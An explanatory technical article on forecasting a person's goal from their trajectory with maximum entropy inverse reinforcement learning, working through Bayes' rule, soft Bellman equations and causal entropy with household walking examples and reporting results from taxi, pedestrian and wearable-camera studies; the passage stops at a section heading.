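# Forecasting a person's goals from their trajectory with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

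## What does it mean to forecast a person's goal from a trajectory?

Forecasting a person's goal means estimating where their current course of action will end while it is still under way. Computer scientists treat this as part of a wider problem, goal recognition, and have tried it on drivers, pedestrians and people wearing cameras. One family of methods, based on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, infers from past behaviour what a person tends to seek or avoid, then compares the person's movements so far with those each possible destination would call for.

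Suppose a woman wearing a small camera has left her study and is walking down a hallway that leads to both the kitchen and the bedroom. For the first few metres, the route to either room is the same. A system that receives the camera's video has to assign a probability to each room before she gets there. In *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rhinehart and Kitani (2016) recorded people in similar situations in homes, offices and a laboratory, with a camera mounted on a hat. The recorded activities took 21.4 seconds on average, so a forecast has to come quickly to be useful.

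### The hallway as a decision process

A program needs a simplified description of the walk. The *state* is the woman's situation in the model, which includes the patch of floor she occupies and, in Rhinehart and Kitani's version, what she is holding and what kind of room she last stopped in. An *action* is a move that changes the state, such as stepping to the next patch of floor or picking up a mug. *Transitions* are the rules that determine which state follows an action taken in a given state. Here they are deterministic, so a step north from a given patch always leads to the same next patch. In other settings, an action can lead to any of several states with different probabilities. The *trajectory* ξ is the sequence of states and actions observed from the starting state s_0, at the study door, to the present state s_t.

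Every step also has a *reward* R(s,a), which is how much taking action a in state s is worth to this person. In walking, most rewards are negative because each step takes effort, and squeezing past a chair takes more. A negative reward is called a cost. Researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s,a) = θ·f(s,a). The features f are measurable facts about the step, such as whether the floor is carpeted or whether she is carrying something, and the weights θ express how much each fact matters to her.

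States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of sequential choice. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as a mug she picked up a minute ago and is still holding.

A *goal* g is the state in which the model assumes the current trajectory will end, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. Rhinehart and Kitani count a place as a goal when the wearer stops there, so a goal can be the kitchen but not wanting coffee. Whether something counts as a goal also depends on the chosen level of description. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) gives the example of going to the bakery, which is an action for someone who wants bread but a goal for someone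 just leaving the house. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which deals with smart glasses, defines goals as requests that a digital assistant could carry out, such as searching whether an item can be recycled. Accuracy figures for "goal inference" are hard to compare without knowing which definition each study used.

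### Next action, path and goal

Three different forecasts about the woman in the hallway are easy to confuse. An action forecast predicts what she will do next, such as turn, keep walking, or reach for a door handle. A path forecast predicts the positions she will pass through over the coming seconds. A goal forecast predicts only where she will end up.

In *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) define action anticipation as predicting upcoming actions from a short video clip without being told the goal. They stress that the same view is compatible with many futures. A basketball player about to shoot may miss to the left, score, or miss to the right, and the player's goal is presumably the same in each case.

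Path forecasting works on a shorter scale. *EgoTraj* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) had 75 people walk through city streets in a headset and tested programs that received 1.5 seconds of movement and predicted the next 3.5. Each person chose their own route between two of seven landmarks. The study compared walks that shared both endpoints by aligning each pair of paths and adding up the distances between them. These totals ranged from 19.3 to 379.4 metres, with a median of 122.8, so people with the same destination can still take very different paths. In the hallway, her path so far is known but her destination is uncertain, because the first few metres are the same for both rooms.

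A path forecast can also do well without using a goal. In the same tests, extending the walker's current velocity gave an average error of 0.24 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for the best trained program using the same motion data. But all of these programs underestimated a sharp turn at an intersection. The walker's earlier motion had given little sign of the turn, so knowing the destination might well have helped.

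### Bayes' rule for goals

The standard way to get from a trajectory to probabilities over goals is Bayes' rule:

P(g|ξ) ∝ P(ξ|g) P(g)

P(g) is the *goal prior*, the probability of the goal before the trajectory is observed. P(ξ|g) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person heading for g would produce the trajectory ξ. Their product is proportional (∝) to the *posterior* P(g|ξ), which is the forecast. Dividing each goal's product by the sum of the products for all goals gives the actual probabilities.

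Suppose that 40 per cent of the woman's past trips from the study ended in the kitchen and 60 per cent in the bedroom. Today she has kept to the left side of the hallway. Suppose also that people move this way on half of their trips to the kitchen and a tenth of their trips to the bedroom.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
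| Bedroom | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The kitchen began as the less probable room and is now more than three times as probable as the other room. Given the prior, the posterior depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, so likelihoods of 0.005 and 0.001 would have given the same result. This is useful because any one long trajectory has a tiny probability under every goal.

The posterior over goals also yields the other two forecasts. Suppose a person heading to the kitchen would turn left at the next corner with probability 0.9, and a person heading to the bedroom would do so with probability 0.2. The chance that she turns left is then 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.2, or about 0.74. Repeating the sum for later steps gives a distribution over paths.

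When two goals lie in the same direction, the likelihood cannot distinguish them, so the forecast depends on the prior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) illustrate this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a taxi heading west through Pittsburgh. Three of the five possible destinations were in the east, and the route so far was a very inefficient way to reach any of them, which nearly ruled them out. The relative probability of the other two depended mainly on how common each was as a destination.

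### Log-odds

The same arithmetic is easier to follow in log-odds. The *odds* of kitchen against bedroom are the ratio of their probabilities, and the *log-odds* are the logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of zero mean that the two rooms are equally probable, and positive log-odds mean that the kitchen is more probable. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the prior log-odds. The prior odds of 0.4 to 0.6 give log-odds of −0.41 (using natural logarithms), and the likelihood ratio of 5 adds 1.61. The total is 1.20, which converts back to a probability of 0.77 for the kitchen.

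If she now walks past the linen cupboard, and kitchen-goers do that twice as often as bedroom-goers, the log odds of the kitchen rise by another 0.69 and its probability rises to 0.87. We can add evidence this way only if the pieces are independent given the goal. "She is moving north" and "she is moving away from the bedroom" may describe the same fact, in which case adding both would count it twice.

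In a Markov decision process the bookkeeping can go step by step. Writing k for the kitchen and b for the bedroom:

log [P(k|ξ) / P(b|ξ)] = log [P(k) / P(b)] + Σ log [P(a|s,k) / P(a|s,b)]

The sum runs over the steps taken so far, and P(a|s,k) is the probability that a person in state s who is bound for the kitchen takes action a. The transition probabilities cancel because they don't depend on which room she wants. Each term in the sum measures how far that step moved the forecast, but its effect on a goal's probability depends on the probability before the step. For example, a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 83 per cent, but raises 99 per cent only to 99.8 per cent.

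### Why the likelihood is the hard part

Counting past trips gives a rough prior, but it does not work for the likelihood. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, while Rhinehart and Kitani's whole dataset contained about 200 activities across five environments. Almost any walk the woman takes will be missing from the data, so counting would give it a likelihood of zero under every goal. We need a general model of how someone with a given goal would move, which can assign a probability to a walk that nobody has recorded.

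Small errors in that model also compound. If it overstates the evidence for the kitchen by a factor of 1.2 at each step, ten steps inflate the odds about sixfold, making the forecast overconfident.

One way to build the model is through rewards. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, assume that people act efficiently to reach their destinations. If that is roughly true, we can work out which routes are probable from the goal and the rewards for different steps. The alternative is to train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict a goal directly from a trajectory, without a model of movement. Rhinehart and Kitani compared their method with several classifiers, including a logistic regression that maps the current state to a goal and a recurrent neural network that takes in the whole sequence.

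The classifier needs no theory of why people walk as they do, and it can use any regularity in the data, including habits that have nothing to do with efficiency. However, *Action Graphs for Performing Goal Recognition Design on Human-Inhabited Environments* names the large amount of labelled training data that such methods need as their main drawback. Vision-language models, which are large systems already trained on images and text, weaken that objection, and Veerabadran and colleagues test how well they infer goals directly from observations.

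The difference between the two approaches is clearer when the surroundings change. Suppose the household puts a bookcase across the direct route to the kitchen. A classifier trained on the old trajectories may now mistake the detour for a trip to the bedroom. With a reward model, one can update the transitions, keep the same rewards, and recompute the probable routes. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues similarly learned a single set of weights from trips to every destination, assuming that drivers weigh roads the same way wherever they are going. These advantages depend on people choosing routes roughly as the model assumes. If they don't, the classifier may well forecast better.

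### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The floor plan doesn't show the costs, so the method has to infer them. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a known reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), also called inverse optimal control, starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If the woman regularly walks around the living-room carpet although crossing it is shorter, the method infers that carpet has a cost for her. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

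In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues forecast drivers' destinations by learning costs from the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers and applying Bayes' rule. They used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among the possible explanations of the drivers' routes. The 2009 work on pedestrians was meant to help robots plan around them. In 2012, *Activity Forecasting*, by Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, applied the approach to video from fixed cameras, with costs for walking on or near things such as grass, pavement and cars. In 2017, Rhinehart and Kitani used a camera worn by the person and added the objects the person was holding to the state.

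In all of this work, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons. First, a constant reward is consistent with whatever the woman does, because every route is then equally good. Second, if she always makes the best choice, her behaviour doesn't reveal the units of the reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, lead to the same best choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If her choices are noisy, scaling up the rewards makes poor routes rarer, so the scale does affect her behaviour. Third, different motives can explain the same habit. She may avoid the carpet to keep it clean, or because the cat sleeps there. Amin and Singh prove that watching the same person in suitably chosen other environments can remove the third kind of ambiguity, but not the first two.

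More data from the same hallway would not determine the person's reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of a person's choice probabilities leaves the reward undetermined. Counting the unknowns makes this result plausible. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The four choice probabilities in each state must sum to one, so behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, 100 too few to determine the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that the inference also requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how choices depend on rewards, and that any simple model will be wrong about people to some degree.

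Much of the ambiguity in the reward is harmless for forecasting. If two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities on the way to the kitchen and on the way to the bedroom, they give every trajectory the same likelihoods and therefore the same posterior over goals. They can predict different behavior once the furniture moves or a new goal appears. The choice between them also matters a good deal to anyone who wants to interpret the weights as a record of what the woman cares about.

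## How does the model learn what a person finds costly or rewarding?

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a learning method needs a rule for choosing among them. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the model with the fewest assumptions beyond certain averages from the person's past behaviour, which the model must reproduce. This calculation gives the weights θ.

### Matching feature totals

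The idea of reproducing averages comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adding up the features along a path gives its feature total, f(path), which might record how many patches of carpet it crosses and how many turns it takes. The average over the woman's recorded trips is the observed feature total, f̃. A model that assigns a probability to every path has an average too, and *feature matching* requires the two to be equal:

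Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. Given the same starting points and destinations, the model's predicted routes should, on average, include the same interstate mileage and number of bridge crossings.

Feature matching works because a path's total reward is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f(path), so the average reward over many trips is θ·f̃. Two behaviors with the same average features therefore earn the same average reward, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng used this to build controllers that perform about as well as an expert, but noted that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward.

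A forecaster needs more than equal performance, because very different behaviour can have the same averages. Suppose three routes lead from the study to the kitchen. They cross zero, one and two patches of carpet and are alike in every other way. On her recorded trips, the woman crossed half a patch on average. All of these distributions match that figure:

| Distribution | No carpet | One patch | Two patches | Average patches | Entropy |
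|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two routes only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Extremes only | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the best behaviour under each of a series of trial rewards, then mixes the results by choosing one at random, with set probabilities, at the start of each trip. The best route here is the one with no carpet if the reward penalises carpet at all, and the one with two patches if it favours carpet at all. Mixing those two gives the "extremes only" row, in which the middle route has a probability of zero. That may be acceptable for a robot that only has to earn the same reward, but it is a poor forecast of a person who sometimes cuts the corner.

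### The least committed distribution

The last column of the table gives the *entropy* of each distribution, −Σ P log P, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy. They were following the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 for choosing among distributions consistent with the known facts. Any other matching distribution would favour some paths over others without support from the feature totals.

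The form of this distribution follows from a short calculation. We want to maximise −Σ P log P while keeping the feature totals equal to f̃ and the probabilities summing to one. The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Calling the multipliers for the features θ and the one for the sum λ, and setting the derivative with respect to each P(path) to zero, gives:

−log P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + λ = 0

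Solving for P(path), and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives:

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(path)) over all paths. The multipliers θ appear where reward weights would, so we can read θ·f(path) as the path's total reward. In the carpet example θ is −0.83, so each extra patch multiplies a route's probability by exp(−0.83), or about 0.43.

Under this distribution, paths with equal total reward are equally probable, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Every path that the transitions allow has a nonzero probability, so an odd detour does not contradict the model. Doubling all the weights would square the odds between any two paths.

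The model makes the least committed forecast that fits the observed features, so it misses any preference that no feature captures. If the woman avoids one corner because the cat sleeps there, and no feature marks that corner, the model will predict that she crosses it as often as any similar corner. Ziebart and colleagues first described Pittsburgh's roads with 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* added a separate feature for every road segment to capture what the general features missed. A model with that many features can memorise the training routes, so the paper also penalised large weights.

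### Adjusting the weights

Outside of toy examples, a computer has to find the weights by repeated correction. It starts with a guess, works out the feature totals that the model expects, and moves the weights in proportion to the error:

θ ← θ + α (f̃ − E[f])

E[f] is the model's expected feature total, and α is the step size, a small positive number. If the expected carpet total is higher than the woman's observed total, the weight on carpet goes down and carpet becomes more costly. In the example, a starting weight of zero makes the three routes equally probable, so the expected total is one patch, while the observed total is half a patch. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to −0.5 and the expected total falls to 0.68. The next step moves the weight to −0.68 and the expected total to 0.58. The corrections shrink until the totals agree, at a weight of −0.83.

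The learning rule also maximises the probability of the recorded trips. The log probability of a trip is θ·f(path) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to θ is the expected feature total. The slope of the average log probability is therefore f̃ − E[f], which is the error in the learning rule. In a deterministic world, as Ziebart and colleagues note, the average log probability has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck on a worse solution.

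This second view also lets researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The learning rule then uses the derivatives of the network's reward instead of the features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the argument from feature matching no longer applies with a neural network, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

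### Summing over all the paths

The expected feature total is an average over every path to the goal, and there are too many paths to list. However, all paths that reach a given state have the same possible continuations from there, so a computer can compute the average one state at a time.

The *partition function* Z_g(s) is the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths from state s to goal g. Each of those paths begins with some action, which earns a reward and leads to a next state s′, so:

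Z_g(s) = Σ_a exp(R(s,a)) Z_g(s′)

The *backward pass* starts with Z_g(g) = 1 at the goal and zero everywhere else, then applies this equation repeatedly. After the first round, the states next to the goal have nonzero values, and after the second, their neighbours do too. After n rounds, Z_g(s) includes every path from s to the goal of up to n steps. On the Pittsburgh road network, which has over 900,000 possible moves between road segments, each round takes one small calculation per move.

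Most implementations work with logarithms, because the numbers would otherwise become too small for a computer to store. The *soft value* is V_g(s) = log Z_g(s), and the value of taking a particular action first is Q_g(s,a). Rewriting the equation in these terms gives the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q_g(s,a) = R(s,a) + V_g(s′)

V_g(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_g(s,a)), with V_g(g) = 0

The probability that a person bound for g takes action a in state s is then:

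π_g(a|s) = exp(Q_g(s,a) − V_g(s))

This *policy* π_g gives each action its share of the total weight of the paths that leave s. Multiplying the step probabilities along a complete path gives the path's probability under the maximum entropy distribution. Each step has probability exp(R(s,a) + V_g(s′) − V_g(s)), so the intermediate soft values cancel in the product. Only the rewards and the two end values remain, which gives exp(total reward) / Z_g(s_0).

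Suppose the woman is walking from the bedroom to the kitchen. She can go through the living room, for a total reward of −2. Or she can step into the hall, with a reward of −1, and then pass a table on its left or right, with a further reward of −1 either way. From the hall, Z is 2 × exp(−1) = 0.74, so the soft value is −0.31. From the bedroom, Q is −1.31 for the hall and −2 for the living room, so the soft value is −0.90. She therefore chooses the hall with probability exp(−1.31 + 0.90), or about two thirds.

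The *forward pass* computes expected feature totals from the policy. It starts with a probability of 1 on the starting state and spreads it according to π_g. In the example, two thirds of the probability reaches the hall, then splits equally between the two sides of the table. The total probability that passes through a state is the expected number of visits to it. Multiplying these visits by the action probabilities and the features, then summing over states and actions, gives the E[f] used in the learning rule.

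### How a log-sum-exp differs from an ordinary maximum

Ordinary planning uses nearly the same equations, but sets the value of a state to the largest Q instead of log Σ exp(Q). In the hall, both actions have a Q of −1, so the ordinary value is −1 and the soft value is −0.31, which is higher by log 2. If the action on one side of the table had a Q of −6 instead, the soft value would be −0.99, and the worse action would barely affect it. With n actions, the soft value lies between the ordinary value and the ordinary value plus log n.

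A soft value depends on how many good routes there are as well as how good the best one is. Opening a second, equally short way from the hall to the kitchen raises the soft value, even though the trip is no shorter.

This sum over paths can fail to converge in a network with loops. Suppose each patch of floor offers three moves, all with the same penalty. The number of paths then roughly triples with each additional step. If the penalty per step is less than log 3, or about 1.10, the long paths together outweigh the direct ones and the sum grows without limit. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, met this problem when learned rewards came close to zero, and managed it by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

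One remedy is to limit the length of the paths, as *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does. Another is to discount later rewards by a factor below one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that repeating the soft Bellman update then converges to the same solution from any starting point.

### One set of weights for every destination

The same weights can be used for every goal, although the soft values depend on the goal. In the taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues, the destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and adds no further cost. Trips to the airport and the stadium differ in the model only in which state is absorbing. Every recorded trip can therefore help estimate the weights, and forecasting a trip to a new destination requires only another backward pass.

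In the earlier example of 100 states and four actions, the same 400 rewards would serve every destination. Separate tables of action probabilities for each destination would have 40,000 entries in total, most of them for combinations of state, action and destination that nobody has recorded.

The second taxi study shows how this lack of data reduces accuracy. Ziebart and colleagues tested forecasts of 55,725 turns by drivers whose destinations were known. One comparison method predicted each turn by counting the turns drivers had previously taken at the same intersection when heading for the same region of the map. It was right 85.8 per cent of the time when the whole map was a single region, which amounts to ignoring the destination. Its accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent when the map was divided into four million regions, because there were few or no earlier trips to count. The maximum entropy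 model used the exact destination and was right 91.0 per cent of the time, or 93.2 per cent with information about traffic and the time of day.

A person's preferences can change from trip to trip. Features can represent these changes when their causes are observable. The taxi model had separate weights for interstates at rush hour, and a household model could have one for crossing carpet with a full cup. If the cause is hidden, such as being late for a train, the learned weights would mix preferences from different kinds of trips. Preferences can also vary by place. Barnes and colleagues trained separate models for different parts of the world and found that each did worse outside its own region.

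### Three routes and label bias

The trip from the bedroom to the kitchen has the same structure as an example Ziebart and colleagues used to compare their model with an earlier kind of model. All three routes have a total reward of −2, so the maximum entropy model assigns each a probability of one third.

The earlier kind of model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the reward of the best single route that begins with that action. From the bedroom, the best route through the hall and the only route through the living room both have a reward of −2, so each action gets 50 per cent. The hall route then divides around the table, so each side gets 25 per cent. The living-room route is therefore twice as probable as either hall route, although all three have the same reward. On the way back, the three routes separate at the kitchen door, so the same model gives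 each a third.

Computer scientists call this effect *label bias*. A route competes only with the alternatives at each fork, so routes through parts of the map with many forks lose probability, and the best route may not be the most probable. This could distort the evidence about a person's goal, because a walk through a room with many branching paths would look less probable than its costs justify.

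Equal thirds can also be wrong. The two routes through the hall differ only in which side of the table they pass, and the woman may think of them as one route. If she first chooses between the hall and the living room without considering the table, a better forecast is 50 per cent for the living room and 25 per cent for each hall route. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that routes with shared stretches of road have correlated attractions, and that transport researchers have developed several corrections for this. The maximum entropy model's forecast depends on what counts as a separate path, which the choice of map determines before learning begins.

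Tran and colleagues also show that economists reached the same soft Bellman equations from a different starting point. In the economists' models, the traveller always picks the best action, but each action has an extra attraction that the researcher can't see. If these hidden attractions are independent and follow the bell-like extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as those above. The forecast may therefore be spread out because the traveller chooses carelessly, or because they choose carefully for reasons the observer doesn't know.

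### How well the learned costs predicted routes

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on taxi trips. They trained each model on 20 per cent of the usable trips, then tested how well it predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination. They also tested the fastest route by estimated travel time, and maximum margin planning, which searches for weights that make the drivers' routes better than any alternative by a clear margin.

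| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90 per cent matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model did best on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Most of its improvement over the fastest route came from learning the costs at all, because the action-by-action model already gained about five of the six and a half points in shared distance. The last column matters more for inferring goals, which depends on the probabilities of routes and not just on the best guess. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave a typical trip nearly three times as much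 probability as the action-by-action model did. Part of that gap may come from a training shortcut that considered only a limited class of reasonably good paths.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the shared distance rose to 82.6 per cent and the proportion of matched trips to 61.0 per cent. That version used information about traffic and the time of day, but it also trained on 80 per cent of the trips and had the extra features for individual roads, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

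The advantage over action-by-action models has been small or absent on a larger scale. Barnes and colleagues compared both kinds on Google Maps trips in nine metropolitan areas. With rewards that were weighted sums of features, the maximum entropy model predicted the exact driving route 45.21 per cent of the time and the action-by-action model 45.24 per cent. The action-by-action model also assigned the real routes higher probability. With the largest reward model, the maximum entropy model was slightly more accurate, at 50.07 per cent against 49.88 per cent. Maximum margin planning did worse, at 42.44 per cent with weighted sums.

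The most accurate method, at 50.30 per cent, was a compromise that weighed all the paths for the first ten steps and then assumed the single best route. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar, considering nearby options and approximating the rest. Label bias made little difference to the predicted route on these roads, though it is a real defect in principle.

The gain can also be small outside driving. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modelled how people in the American Time Use Survey spent a day. Their model needed an average of 118.3 bits to encode a day's activities, compared with 122.6 for a model in which each activity depends only on the one before.

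### When the outcome depends on chance

So far, each action has led to a known next state. Suppose there is also a quick way to the kitchen through the garden, but someone locks the garden door half the time, and the woman can't tell until she gets there. The total reward is −1 if the door is open and −10 if it is locked, because she then has to walk all the way round. The indoor route always gives −2.

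The 2008 method approximated the effect of chance by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of the events along it. The garden route then has a weight of 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × exp(−10), or 0.184, against exp(−2), or 0.135, for the indoor route. The model therefore gives her a 58 per cent chance of choosing the garden. It also implies that when she does, the door will be open more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because it treats the open-door path as one she can choose at an extra cost of log 2.

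*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this. In its method, the probability of each action can depend only on the states and actions up to that moment, not on how later events turn out. The method maximises *causal entropy*, the expected sum of the uncertainty in each choice given what the person knows when making it. Causal entropy leaves out the randomness of the world. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would favour actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain.

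Only one of the soft Bellman equations changes:

Q_g(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_g(s′)

The person now averages over the possible next states, and the log-sum-exp applies only to her own choices. The garden has a Q of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.5, against −2 for the indoor route, so she chooses the garden about 3 per cent of the time. When every action has only one possible outcome, the average has a single term and the two methods agree. V_g(s) is no longer the logarithm of a simple sum over paths if outcomes are random.

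Ziebart and colleagues tested the correction in a simulated chase on a four-by-four grid, where three agents pursued or avoided one another and their attempts to move sometimes failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than a model that summed over future chance outcomes. The agents followed computed strategies, so the test is better evidence for the mathematics than for the model as a description of people.

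Maximum causal entropy also comes with a guarantee about its worst case. The *log-loss* of a forecast is −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes are very costly. Imagine an opponent who may choose any behaviour that has the observed feature totals. The maximum causal entropy policy π achieves the lowest possible log-loss against the worst such choice P̃:

min_π max_P̃ E_P̃[−Σ log π(a_t|s_t)]

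In the carpet example, the maximum entropy forecast has an average log-loss of 0.90 for any behaviour that averages half a patch. A forecast that gave probability only to the first two routes would have an infinite loss the first time the woman walked straight across. Giving each route a probability of one third would avoid infinite loss, but the loss would be 1.10.

The guarantee assumes exact feature totals and known transition probabilities, but both are usually estimated from limited data. A forecaster who knew something about the woman's habits beyond the feature totals could also do better. And the guarantee covers her actions on the way to a given goal, not the probabilities of the goals themselves.

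## How does a value function become a likelihood over goals?

Bayes' rule needs the likelihood of the woman's trajectory under each goal. The policy π_g gives the probability of each step for a person heading to g, so multiplying these probabilities along the trajectory gives the likelihood. In a deterministic world, nearly all the terms in that product cancel, so the forecast depends on only two soft values per goal, those of the state where she started and the state she is in now.

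### Adding up the steps

By the soft Bellman equations, the log probability of a step from s to s′ is:

log π_g(a|s) = R(s,a) + V_g(s′) − V_g(s)

A log probability can't be above zero, so a step with a reward of −1 can raise the soft value by at most 1. Almost everyone heading for g takes such a step if it raises the value by nearly 1, but few do if it lowers the value.

The log-likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of these terms. For three steps, the soft values contribute:

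[V_g(s_1) − V_g(s_0)] + [V_g(s_2) − V_g(s_1)] + [V_g(s_3) − V_g(s_2)]

In this telescoping sum, V_g(s_1) and V_g(s_2) cancel, as the intermediate values did for a complete path. For any number of steps t, writing R(ξ) for the total reward collected so far, it leaves:

log P(ξ|g) = R(ξ) + V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0)

The collected reward is the same for every goal. The woman has crossed the same patches of carpet whichever room she is going to, and the model assumes that carpet costs her the same on every trip. The factor exp(R(ξ)) therefore appears in every goal's likelihood, and it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over goals. The forecast is:

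P(g|ξ) ∝ P(g) exp(V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0))

Adding up the weights of paths gives the same result. Among all complete routes from s_0 to g, those that begin with her path so far, ξ, have a total weight of exp(R(ξ)) Z_g(s_t). All the routes together have a weight of Z_g(s_0). The likelihood is the first weight divided by the second. Since V_g is the logarithm of Z_g, the ratio Z_g(s_t) / Z_g(s_0) equals exp(V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0)).

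A program can also update the forecast without storing the trajectory. After each new step, it multiplies each goal's current probability by exp(V_g(s_{t+1}) − V_g(s_t)) and rescales the results so they sum to one.

### A step to a junction

Suppose the woman is at a point S. She can go straight to the bedroom at a cost of 2, or step to a junction J at a cost of 1. From J, two routes lead to the kitchen at a cost of 2 each, and one leads to the bedroom at a cost of 4. She can't turn back, and the two rooms have equal priors. She steps to J.

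| | Kitchen | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Z from S | exp(−1) × 2 exp(−2) = 0.0996 | exp(−2) + exp(−1) × exp(−4) = 0.1421 |
| Z from J | 2 exp(−2) = 0.2707 | exp(−4) = 0.0183 |
| Soft value at S | −2.31 | −1.95 |
| Soft value at J | −1.31 | −4.00 |
| Change in soft value | +1.00 | −2.05 |
| Z from J divided by Z from S | 2.718 | 0.129 |
| Posterior | 0.955 | 0.045 |

The posterior for the kitchen is 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.129), or 0.955. The step raises the log-odds of the kitchen by 1.00 + 2.05 = 3.05.

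The ratio for the kitchen is above one, so it can't be a probability. Both ratios leave out the reward of the step itself, and multiplying them by exp(−1) gives the likelihoods, which are 1 for the kitchen and 0.047 for the bedroom. Everyone going to the kitchen has to pass through J, while about 5 per cent of people going to the bedroom take the long way round.

The second kitchen route makes no difference here because it doubles the path sums from both J and S and leaves their ratio the same. If it ran directly from S instead, at a cost of 3, only half of the people going to the kitchen would step to J, and the posterior would change to 0.91.

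### The same formula in three notations

Ziebart and colleagues wrote the formula in 2008 as a ratio of path sums. For a taxi that has driven from A to B, the probability of a destination is proportional to its prior multiplied by:

Σ_{paths from B} exp(θ·f(path)) / Σ_{paths from A} exp(θ·f(path))

Both sums run over paths that end at the destination, so they equal Z_g(s_t) and Z_g(s_0). *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart et al.) uses the same ratio with exp(−cost) in place of exp(reward).

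For pedestrians on video, Kitani and colleagues wrote the likelihood as:

exp(V_u(g) − V(g))

Here u is the sequence of positions reported by a tracking program, and both values are logarithms of sums over paths from the starting point to g. V(g) is our V_g(s_0). The sum in V_u(g) weights each path by how well it fits the reported positions. If the tracker were perfect, only paths that begin with the observed trajectory would count, and V_u(g) would be R(ξ) + V_g(s_t). The collected reward R(ξ) would then cancel as before.

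Real trackers make errors, so the sum has to cover every path the person might have taken. If the weights equal the true error probabilities, the ratio is exactly the probability of the tracker's reports given the goal. Kitani and colleagues let training adjust how strongly the reports counted, and describe their result as an approximation.

DARKO, Rhinehart and Kitani's system for wearable cameras, uses:

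exp(V_{s_t}(g) − V_{s_0}(g))

This differs from our formula only in writing the state as the subscript and the goal in the brackets. Both papers describe the difference in value as progress towards a goal, which is accurate if we measure progress in reward rather than metres.

### Why the formula subtracts the starting value

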